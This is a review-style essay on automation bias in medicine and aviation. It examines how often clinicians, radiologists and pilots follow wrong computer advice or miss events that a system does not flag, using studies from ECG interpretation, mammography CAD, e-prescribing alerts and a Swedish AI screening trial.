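Sowan and colleagues (2006) studied paediatric intensive care nurses, who checked the settings of drug infusion pumps against either a computer-generated order or a handwritten one. The nurses missed 38 of 72 wrong settings with the computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 with the handwritten orders (P = 0.07). But the orders were the standard for detecting errors in the pump settings, so nurses who followed the computer's order exactly would have found every mistake. Goddard also notes that errors tended to be more common among nurses who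 worked out doses on a calculator and ignored the table printed on the computer's order, so if anything, those nurses relied on the system too little.

| Study | Wrong decisions with the computer | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) |
| Tsai and colleagues | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) |
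| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) |
| Sowan and colleagues | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Southern's row also has a fault, because it appears to count each resident twice. Its denominators, 112 and 98, are exactly double the number of residents in the two groups, 56 and 49. The error counts fit a total that includes each resident once for reading the tracing (28 and 20 errors) and once for recommending treatment (17 and 5).

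Correcting these problems changes the result less than one might expect. The pooled risk ratio is about 1.22 (1.06 to 1.40) without Sowan's study and with each of Southern's residents counted once for reading the tracing. That interval is still too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated answers from the same person as independent. Hillson's 120 answers came from 40 doctors and Tsai's 360 from 30. The three remaining studies also used few computer errors: three misleading reports, 12 wrong findings and one tracing. Other errors might be much easier or harder to spot, just as Hillson's three cases differed from one another.

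These few studies support the conclusion that a wrong computer reading makes doctors more likely to misread a heart tracing. All of them found an effect in that direction, and the interval around the corrected estimate still narrowly excludes no effect. But they can't establish 26% as a general rate for decision support, because the ratio depends on how often people would have made the same mistake without the system. The ratio would probably also be larger if every study had counted only the errors that matched the system's.

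### Computer readings of heart tracings in practice

Doctors in the three tracing studies worked on cases that the researchers had chosen, and they used a technology that helps on average. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted the tracings of 180 patients whose true diagnoses were known from other evidence. Their average accuracy was 54% before they saw the computer's report and 62% afterwards. The computer was right in 76% of cases. The readers therefore gained from its advice but still rejected a good deal of correct advice, much like the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment.

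The gain depends on the computer being right. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), 30 junior doctors, half of them in cardiology, interpreted 100 tracings alone and then again with a single suggested diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong half the time. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy and wrong ones reduced it substantially, even though they had already read the same tracings unaided. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. A program wrong half the time is far less accurate than any a hospital would buy, so one might have expected the doctors to learn to ignore it.

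In the Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues, doctors accepted nearly half of the wrong readings. An earlier field study, *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun and colleagues, 2004), reviewed 2,298 tracings that software had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong for 442 of them (19%), from 382 patients. The ordering doctor corrected the mistake for 290 of these patients and accepted it for 92 (24%).

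Goddard reports that 39 of Bogun's patients received unnecessary drugs, including anticoagulants, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three left with a recorded diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the computer's mistake. Such a diagnosis can stay in a patient's notes and influence later doctors who never see the original tracing. Doctors with more training in heart disease corrected the software more often, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Neither study shows how many of these patients would have received the same wrong diagnosis without the software.

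### Right answers lost after a consultation

Goddard's range of 6% to 11% for negative consultations comes from four before-and-after studies. Friedman and colleagues' study of QMR and Iliad had the lowest rate, 6%, and twice as many of its consultations (12%) supplied a correct diagnosis that the user had missed. Berner and colleagues (2003) found negative consultations in 21 of 272 cases (8%).

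The two remaining studies instead tested whether searching for information helped clinicians answer questions. In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook and colleagues (2005) asked 75 doctors and nurses to answer clinical questions before and after searching an online library. McKibbon and colleagues (2006) gave 23 primary care physicians a similar task, but let them choose their own electronic sources. Among the 46 answers analysed, all of which the physicians had searched for, six changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, a net gain of one correct answer.

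| Study | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong, as a share of all cases | Right to wrong, as a share of answers that were right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 39.5% | 45.4% | 6% | About 15% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | 29% | 50% | 7% | About 25% |
| McKibbon and colleagues | 39% | 41% | 11% | 28% (5 of 18) |

The last column shows that users gave up between about one in seven and one in four of their correct answers, compared with one in ten in Goddard's own experiment. McKibbon's rate is very uncertain because it is based on only five negative consultations in 46 answers, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 23%.

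These figures do not measure how often people follow wrong advice. A search of a medical library does not recommend an answer, and the physician may have found an outdated article, misunderstood a good one or had second thoughts. QMR and Iliad produced a list of possible diseases, so the user could have picked a wrong one when the right one was also listed. None of the three studies had a separate group reconsider its answers without help. Negative consultations are good evidence that consulting a computer can leave people worse off in particular cases, but the controlled studies are better evidence that the computer's mistake is the cause.

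The Westbrook and McKibbon studies also show that the negative rate is a poor guide to a system's overall value. The rates were fairly close, at 7% and 11%, but Westbrook's clinicians raised their score by 21 percentage points, while McKibbon's physicians barely improved.

### Experienced readers and wrong mammogram ratings

Most of the doctors in the controlled heart-tracing studies were generalists or still in training, so they had reason to defer to a computer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested specialists. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

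| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating about twice as often as the others, but still less than half the time.

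The drop of up to 60 percentage points is much larger than any in the studies Goddard pooled, mainly because it combines the help radiologists got from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment does not show how they would have done alone. The scoring was also strict, since a rating one step off on the scale counted as wrong, even though such an error does not always change what happens to the patient.

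Dratsch and his colleagues wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves and decided which would be wrong. This let them control the errors, but a real system's mistakes might be concentrated in unusual images or look less plausible to a radiologist. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably also encouraged trust, although a hospital that introduces an accurate product would create much the same experience. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment among nine key studies. He notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or from designs with important limits, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

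Expertise also offered some protection in other studies. Heart specialists in Bogun's study corrected more errors, and Goddard found that inexperienced users were more often misled, though experienced ones could be too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that experts may also benefit less from AI support than non-experts, though some results were mixed. The staff who gain most from a system are therefore more likely to miss its mistakes.

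### Wrong advice when better information is in view

A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only recheck the same ambiguous image. The students in Skitka's simulated flights, by contrast, could check gauges they knew were right, but they still followed the computer aid's wrong instructions an average of 3.92 out of six times (65%). Goddard adds that 23% of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

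These participants were students who risked nothing by being wrong, but professional pilots have also shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message. Layton and colleagues (1994) studied a slower decision by asking 30 airline pilots to replan a flight around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning tool. In the hardest case, one version automatically suggested a poor route, and 40% of the pilots who used it accepted a poor plan, compared with 10% of those who had to sketch their own routes. Each group had about ten pilots, so the difference was about three people.

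Layton's observations of how the pilots worked are more useful than the percentages. Pilots who received the suggestion thought less, or not at all, about how uncertain the weather forecast was. Yet many of them generated other routes and compared them with the computer's, so they had not accepted the suggestion blindly. A suggestion can apparently mislead even people who examine it, by changing what they consider. Such errors fall outside the strict definition of automation bias.

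### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

People also follow bad advice from colleagues. If they follow a computer's mistakes no more readily than a person's, the problem may lie in taking advice from any source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this by giving identical advice two different labels. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but about half of the participants were told that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. Both sources were described as performing as well as experts.

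The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group, but accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was correct. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they still followed it.

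Gaube and colleagues also found that 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians accepted all the wrong advice they received. They call these participants susceptible. In contrast, 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all the wrong advice. These shares imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%.

"Every time" here means twice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both by luck, which is close to what happened. The result is therefore weak evidence that some doctors are gullible by nature, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled. The differences between X-rays were clearer. Wrong advice did the most damage on images where the abnormality was in a place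 that readers commonly overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

Like Dratsch's experiment, this one lacks a baseline, since nobody read the X-rays without advice. The scoring was also lenient, because participants who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a correct one even if their alternative was also wrong. The label had no significant effect, but the results do not rule out a small one, particularly among the non-radiologists (P = 0.08).

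Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) reached a similar conclusion about public administration in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this as finding no automation bias. They use the term more narrowly than most medical researchers, to mean a preference for machine advice over human advice, so their result does not mean that participants resisted wrong advice.

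Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for what they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits their existing beliefs. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, the main finding was that participants followed a negative assessment more readily when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Members of the public showed this pattern whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants, who were tested shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in the handling of childcare benefits, did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

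Whether people think a machine or a person is advising them, then, seems to matter little for the errors they make. In practice, though, a program's flaws affect more people than a colleague's do, because the program gives the same wrong advice wherever it is installed, while only a few people consult the colleague.

### People who rejected wrong advice

Some users do catch a system's mistakes. The best-known example comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program gives screeners a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the program to calculate some scores from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Screeners were less likely to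 follow the program when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

This is stronger evidence in one respect than most of the experiments, because the screeners were making real decisions and the errors were genuine. They also had much more information than the score, including the caller's allegations and the county's records on the family, while Gaube's physicians had an X-ray and a short history. However, the Allegheny study was observational, and the screeners did not catch every error. A score made badly wrong by a data fault may also be easier to recognise than a plausible misdiagnosis.

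In some studies of computer-aided detection, the software's mistakes did not mislead radiologists either. Kobayashi and colleagues (1996) found this with 16 radiologists looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays. They thought the false marks did not mislead the radiologists because the software marked things that a radiologist would rarely mistake for a nodule. In a small study by Moberg and colleagues (2001), the software correctly cleared only 38% of the mammograms without cancer, yet the three radiologists who used it became no worse at clearing them. Goddard's review includes both studies and several others that found no automation bias even though the system made mistakes.

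False marks have done harm elsewhere. Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that after breast screening centres introduced detection software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. The larger, later comparison by Lehman and colleagues found no such fall in specificity. Petrick and colleagues (2008) tested four radiologists who used detection software to look for polyps, small growths in the bowel. One of them cleared 33 of 39 healthy patients without the software but only 23 with it. The same radiologist had the largest gain in finding polyps, detecting 18 of the 21 smallest with the software and 12 without it. Readers who are willing to act on the software's marks will find more disease, but they will also raise more false alarms unless they can tell which marks are wrong.

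People can also correct a system without understanding what is wrong with it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people to choose job applicants with the help of scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Some participants saw scores that were biased against applicants from an ethnic minority. They changed more scores than the other participants did, so they relied less on the faulty system. But when the researchers asked them directly, about 60% had not noticed the bias. An employer therefore might not learn of such a fault from staff, even if they were already correcting some of its results.

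## Missing what the system does not flag

The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County could look at a faulty score and decide it seemed wrong. But when a system misses a problem, it shows nothing, so the user has to notice the problem unprompted.

### Silent events in a simulated flight

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how often people miss events that a computer aid does not flag. It used the simulated flights in which students often followed the aid's wrong instructions. While steering, each student watched a square move across a map and pressed a red or blue button as it passed each coloured triangle, as if radioing the aircraft's position. When one gauge entered its red zone, the student pressed the matching button, and when three entered together, a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds if nobody responded. Half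 of the students had no aid, so their results show how many events people miss on their own.

After two practice flights with feedback, each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. These contained 100 events: 22 on the map, 22 involving three gauges and 56 involving one. Skitka scored the six events that the aid did not flag leniently, counting any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event.

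| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.08 | About 6 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The events were not hard to see, since the unaided students almost always noticed them. The aided group still did better overall because the aid helped them with the other 88 events.

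Accounts of the experiment disagree on two points. In her NASA report, Skitka writes that the aided students were 65% accurate on the silent events, but her own averages give 59%. Aviation Today, reporting on the published article, gives a miss rate of 41%, which matches the 59%. The rate at which students followed wrong instructions was 65%. In the abstract of the 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues write that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but the aided students had higher total scores in the NASA report.

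The averages also give a rough idea of how reliable such an aid has to be. Each correct announcement added about 0.13 correct responses, each event the aid missed removed about 0.38, and each wrong instruction removed about 0.65. One missed event therefore cancelled the benefit of about three correct announcements, and one wrong instruction cancelled the benefit of about five. The aid in the experiment failed on 12% of events. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, and misses and wrong instructions had been equally common, it would have stopped helping on average once it failed on about 20%. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit one missed warning can matter more than dozens of routine ones.

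The students underestimated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain the misses. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Moray and Inagaki defend operators who miss signals by arguing that looking away from a dependable gauge can be sensible if other tasks benefit. There was no clear sign of such a benefit here, as the aided students steered no more accurately than the others and found the session just as difficult.

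Some people were more prone to these errors than others. In a follow-up experiment, 96 crews of one or two students all had the aid. They averaged 1.85 misses out of six, but about half missed none.

### Prescribing errors without an alert

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing program. Each scenario gave a short patient history and three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

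The program gave no alerts in three of the scenarios, and the students knew it was not checking their orders. In three others, it correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. In the remaining three, it failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and gave a false alarm about a safe one. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always check the alerts against the program's built-in drug reference.

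| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Student missed the prescribing error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues call all the mistakes in the second row omission errors and all those in the third row commission errors. But the program can't have caused the mistakes that students made without alerts, so its effect is the difference between the columns. Incorrect alerts raised the share of missed errors by 28.7 percentage points, so students failed to catch more than half of the errors they would have caught with no alerts. The share of scenarios in which they left out a safe medicine rose by 56.9 points.

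The 8.3% of errors that students missed despite a correct alert are cases of underreliance, because the students saw the alert and overrode it. They often explained that the patient needed treatment for the condition or already took the medicine regularly.

Lyell and colleagues also report that incorrect alerts increased total prescribing errors by 86.6%, from 320 to 597. These are raw counts, and more of the scenarios analysed had incorrect alerts than had none, so the increase per scenario was smaller, at about 70%.

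Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines made much difference. With incorrect alerts, students missed 79.2% of the errors in short lists and 75.0% in long ones. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long lists were not hard enough to test the effect of complexity, because students without alerts also did about equally well on both kinds of list.

### How good the alerts have to be

For a hospital, the more useful question is how many mistakes a program can make before it does more harm than good. Lyell's figures allow a rough answer. Suppose that the alerts catch a share *c* of prescribing errors, and that students behave as they did in the experiment:

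share of errors missed = 8.3% × *c* + 77.8% × (1 − *c*)

If *c* is more than about 41%, this is lower than the 49.1% that students missed without alerts. By this measure, a program could overlook more than half of all prescribing errors and still be better than no program.

False alarms leave much less room. If they occur in a share *f* of scenarios, then:

share of scenarios with a safe medicine left out = 5.3% × (1 − *f*) + 64.3% × *f*

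This stays below the 7.4% without alerts only if *f* is less than about 3.5%, or one scenario in 28. Even that limit is uncertain, because it depends on the small difference between 7.4% and 5.3%, which was not statistically significant. If correct alerts do not make students less likely to leave out safe medicines, any false alarm will add to these mistakes.

A program could exceed this limit and still be useful. If a missed error and an omitted safe medicine count equally, alerts that caught 80% of errors would reduce total mistakes even with false alarms in nearly half of all scenarios. A hospital would want to weigh the two kinds of mistake by the harm they do, which will differ between, say, omitting a painkiller and omitting an anticoagulant.

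The calculation assumes that people behave the same way however reliable the program is, which is unlikely. Hospital doctors who receive a stream of unimportant alerts override more than 90% of them, whereas the students obeyed most of the false alarms. Frequent false alarms in a hospital therefore probably cause fewer commission errors than the calculation predicts, but they also lead doctors to dismiss valid warnings. When a program rarely misses an error, its users have less reason to check for themselves, so each miss may be more likely to reach the patient than the 77.8% in the experiment suggests.

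The calculation also treats missing alerts and false alarms as separate influences, although every scenario with incorrect alerts contained both. A student who saw a warning about a safe medicine may have concluded that the program had found the problem and stopped looking, but might have kept searching if there had been no warning. If so, 77.8% overstates the effect of missing alerts alone, and alerts could be useful even if they caught fewer than 41% of errors.

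### Cancers without a mark

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw a suggested rating with every image, but the computer-aided detection software used in mammography leaves some cancers unmarked. Paul Taylor and colleagues ran a British trial in which 50 experienced professionals, most of them radiologists, read 180 mammograms both with and without such software. Taylor's team found no significant effect on the readers' sensitivity or specificity. However, the software left only about 16 of the 60 cancers unmarked, too few to show how readers respond when a cancer is unmarked.

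For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a harder set of 60 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and put no mark on nine. Twenty readers from the British trial read the set with the software's marks and recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% in the trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so Alberdi and colleagues gave the same mammograms without the marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

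| Cancers in the set | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 not marked at all | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The largest difference was for the unmarked cancers, and it persisted when Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram. Readers with the software then recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

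The comparison is weakened by the lack of random assignment, which was impossible because Alberdi and colleagues arranged the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and slightly fewer healthy women, though neither difference was statistically significant. These readers may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Such reluctance would matter most for faint cancers, which software also tends to miss, so it could account for part of the 25-point gap. Weaker qualifications are a less likely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

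The readers had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. Each set of 60 in the British trial had contained only one or two unmarked cancers, along with 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set contained nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, and nobody told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

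Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the missing marks may have led readers to search unmarked images less thoroughly, or to dismiss something suspicious because the software had not marked it, which the American rules forbid. They found a hint of such dismissals in the British trial, where readers who had been unsure about a healthy mammogram tended to decide better with the software. Readers who took the absence of marks as reassurance would spare some healthy women further tests but would also miss some cancers.

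Detection software can also make radiologists more willing to recall women for further tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms that had originally been judged clear, from women who later developed cancer, mixed with mammograms from healthy women. The software marked the cancer in only 16 of 31 cases, but the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it. They also recalled healthy women more often, in 23.9% of readings with the software and 16.9% without it. These totals do not separate marked cancers from unmarked ones, so the general increase in recalls could hide omission errors on particular images.

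### Readers who gained and readers who lost

An average effect of zero, as in the British trial, can mean that the software had no effect or that it helped some readers and hindered others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to find out which. Using the readings made without the software, they measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's ability by the share of women with cancer the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. They then estimated how the software changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of ability and difficulty.

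The 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most able readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). This amounts to about 32 more correct recalls for the larger group and 13 fewer for the smaller one.

The software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, so it was least likely to mark the cancers that readers most needed help finding. Skilled readers' accuracy could suffer most if they took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

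This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. When they separated the cancers that the software had marked correctly from the others, the six readers showed no significant loss on either set, so the data do not link the harm to missing marks.

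Chance may also have exaggerated the loss. The six readers were put in the top group because they scored well without the software, and people selected for a high score usually do somewhat worse the next time. Without the software, they recalled 40% of the women with harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. With it, they recalled about 26%. If their initial advantage was mostly luck, much of the fall would have happened anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues think this unlikely, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to the share of cancers they found.

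A smaller experiment leaves the question open. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* reports results for 20 readers on healthy mammograms and cancers that appeared as masses. With the software, the average sensitivity of the seven more experienced readers fell from 74.3% to 73.3%, while that of the other 13 rose from 63.1% to 68.2%. Among the experienced readers, sensitivity fell for the four with high averages and rose for the three with lower averages. This fits the idea that the software hinders the best readers, but chance would produce the same pattern.

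### Results from screening programmes

Laboratory sets contain far more cancer than ordinary screening does, and readers know that no patient depends on their answers. Outcome studies avoid both problems by comparing the results of real screening with and without the software.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) found more false alarms and about 20% more biopsies after centres introduced detection software. Their study covered more than 429,000 mammograms, according to Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms (P = 0.09). Detection of invasive cancers, which are more dangerous, did not rise similarly. Many radiologists rejected the study's design and conclusions, but prominent critics of the study shared the concern that some colleagues were misusing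 the software. "Nobody knows how widespread misuse is," one said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection*.

The later comparison by Lehman and colleagues covered more than 300,000 women and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, as *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* notes. It found no average benefit from the software. Among radiologists who had worked both with and without it, sensitivity was about six percentage points lower when they used it.

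Neither study can show how much of this was overreliance. Both compare final decisions with later diagnoses, but they do not establish whether the software had marked each missed cancer or whether the radiologist would have found it alone. A radiologist who misses a cancer after dismissing a correct mark has relied on the software too little, but in these comparisons that miss looks the same as an omission error. Differences between the women, the equipment or the facilities could also explain a gap of a few points.

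A finding of no difference is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that the software marks 80 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working alone find 68 of those 80 and 17 of the other 20, for a total of 85. With the software, they find 71 of the marked cancers and 14 of the unmarked ones. The total is still 85, so an outcome study would show no effect, even though the radiologists missed three unmarked cancers that they would have found alone. To detect this, researchers need to know which cancers the software marked and how radiologists read the same images without it.

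### The Swedish trial

Later software uses machine learning trained on large collections of mammograms, and it has done much better in a randomised trial. Swedish researchers assigned 105,934 women to screening with an AI system or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists displayed these marks only after first reading the mammogram themselves.

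*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

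| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no additional false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.65 to 1.18), but the result ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit.

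The improvement in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity counts every additional cancer found by screening as a success. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of cancers to begin with, so most of the additional ones would probably have been found later without AI or, in some cases, never.

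Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged rate of false positives that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias. This is reasonable evidence against commission errors. The radiologists also rejected many of the system's strongest warnings. They were told to recall women the system placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. However, the false-positive rate cannot reveal omission errors, because a radiologist who misses a cancer by trusting a low score too much does not recall the woman and so adds no false positive.

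Interval cancers are a better test, and the trial gives some reassurance that overreliance on low scores did not outweigh the system's benefits, though it does not show that there was no overreliance. The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Among the first 40,000 women screened with AI, radiologists found six cancers in about 30,500 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, so even a radiologist who read this group carelessly would have missed few of the cancers found at screening. Cancers that surface later are more of a concern, because in earlier studies of the same software, 55% of interval cancers had come from mammograms with scores below 10, the group that only one radiologist read in the trial.

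The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening, so it can't separate the effect of the software on a radiologist's judgment from the effect of giving high-risk mammograms a second reader. It also involved only 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, at one reading centre. Even so, because the trial was randomised, its evidence of overall benefit is much stronger than the earlier outcome studies' evidence of harm.

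Radiologists' behaviour may change as they get used to the system. The advantage in cancers found grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that practice and growing trust in the AI may have contributed. Lång and colleagues warned that proof of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the system too much over time. Screening for the trial lasted 20 months, which may be too short to show whether they do.

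## Why users stop checking

Most of the experiments so far record users' errors but not what users did just before making them. A student who obeyed a wrong instruction in Skitka's simulated flights may not have looked at the gauges, may have looked without taking in what they showed, or may have read them correctly and believed the computer anyway. The remedy depends on which happened. Moving the gauges next to the alert would help a student who had not looked, but not one who had read them and still believed the computer.

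### Attention and competing tasks

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both come from the way people divide their attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to a task that automation seems to be handling well. The size of this drop depends on their attitude to automation, their other work and how reliable the system has been. As long as the system works, the neglect does no harm and leaves time for other tasks, so it becomes a habit. Noticing a failure would weaken the habit, but people who have stopped checking notice few failures. When the system eventually fails, they miss problems it didn't warn them about or act on wrong advice without seeing the evidence against it.

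The model fits the research on monitoring well. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who steered and managed fuel by hand often missed the failures of an automated routine. When the same researchers had people only monitor the routine, the participants detected failures very well, however reliable it was. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

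The model fits some other results less well. If the students in Skitka's simulation had moved their attention from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered better than the students without an aid, but they did not. The model is also hard to disprove because it allows personality, workload and the system's record to affect attention in combination. Unless researchers measure where people look, it can fit almost any pattern of errors.

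### The effort of checking

Human factors researchers generally believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined this belief in a review of 40 studies, six of them from healthcare. They rated each task for verification complexity, roughly how much information a person has to find and combine to check the system's output. A pilot can check an engine warning by glancing at a gauge, but a doctor may have to go through a whole case to check a suggested diagnosis.

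"Automation bias and verification complexity: a systematic review" (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias in people doing a single task as well as in people multitasking. These single tasks usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they were hard to check. This is a good reason to doubt that automation bias requires multitasking, but weaker evidence that the effort of checking causes it. Few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group, and tasks that are hard to check differ from easy ones in other ways.

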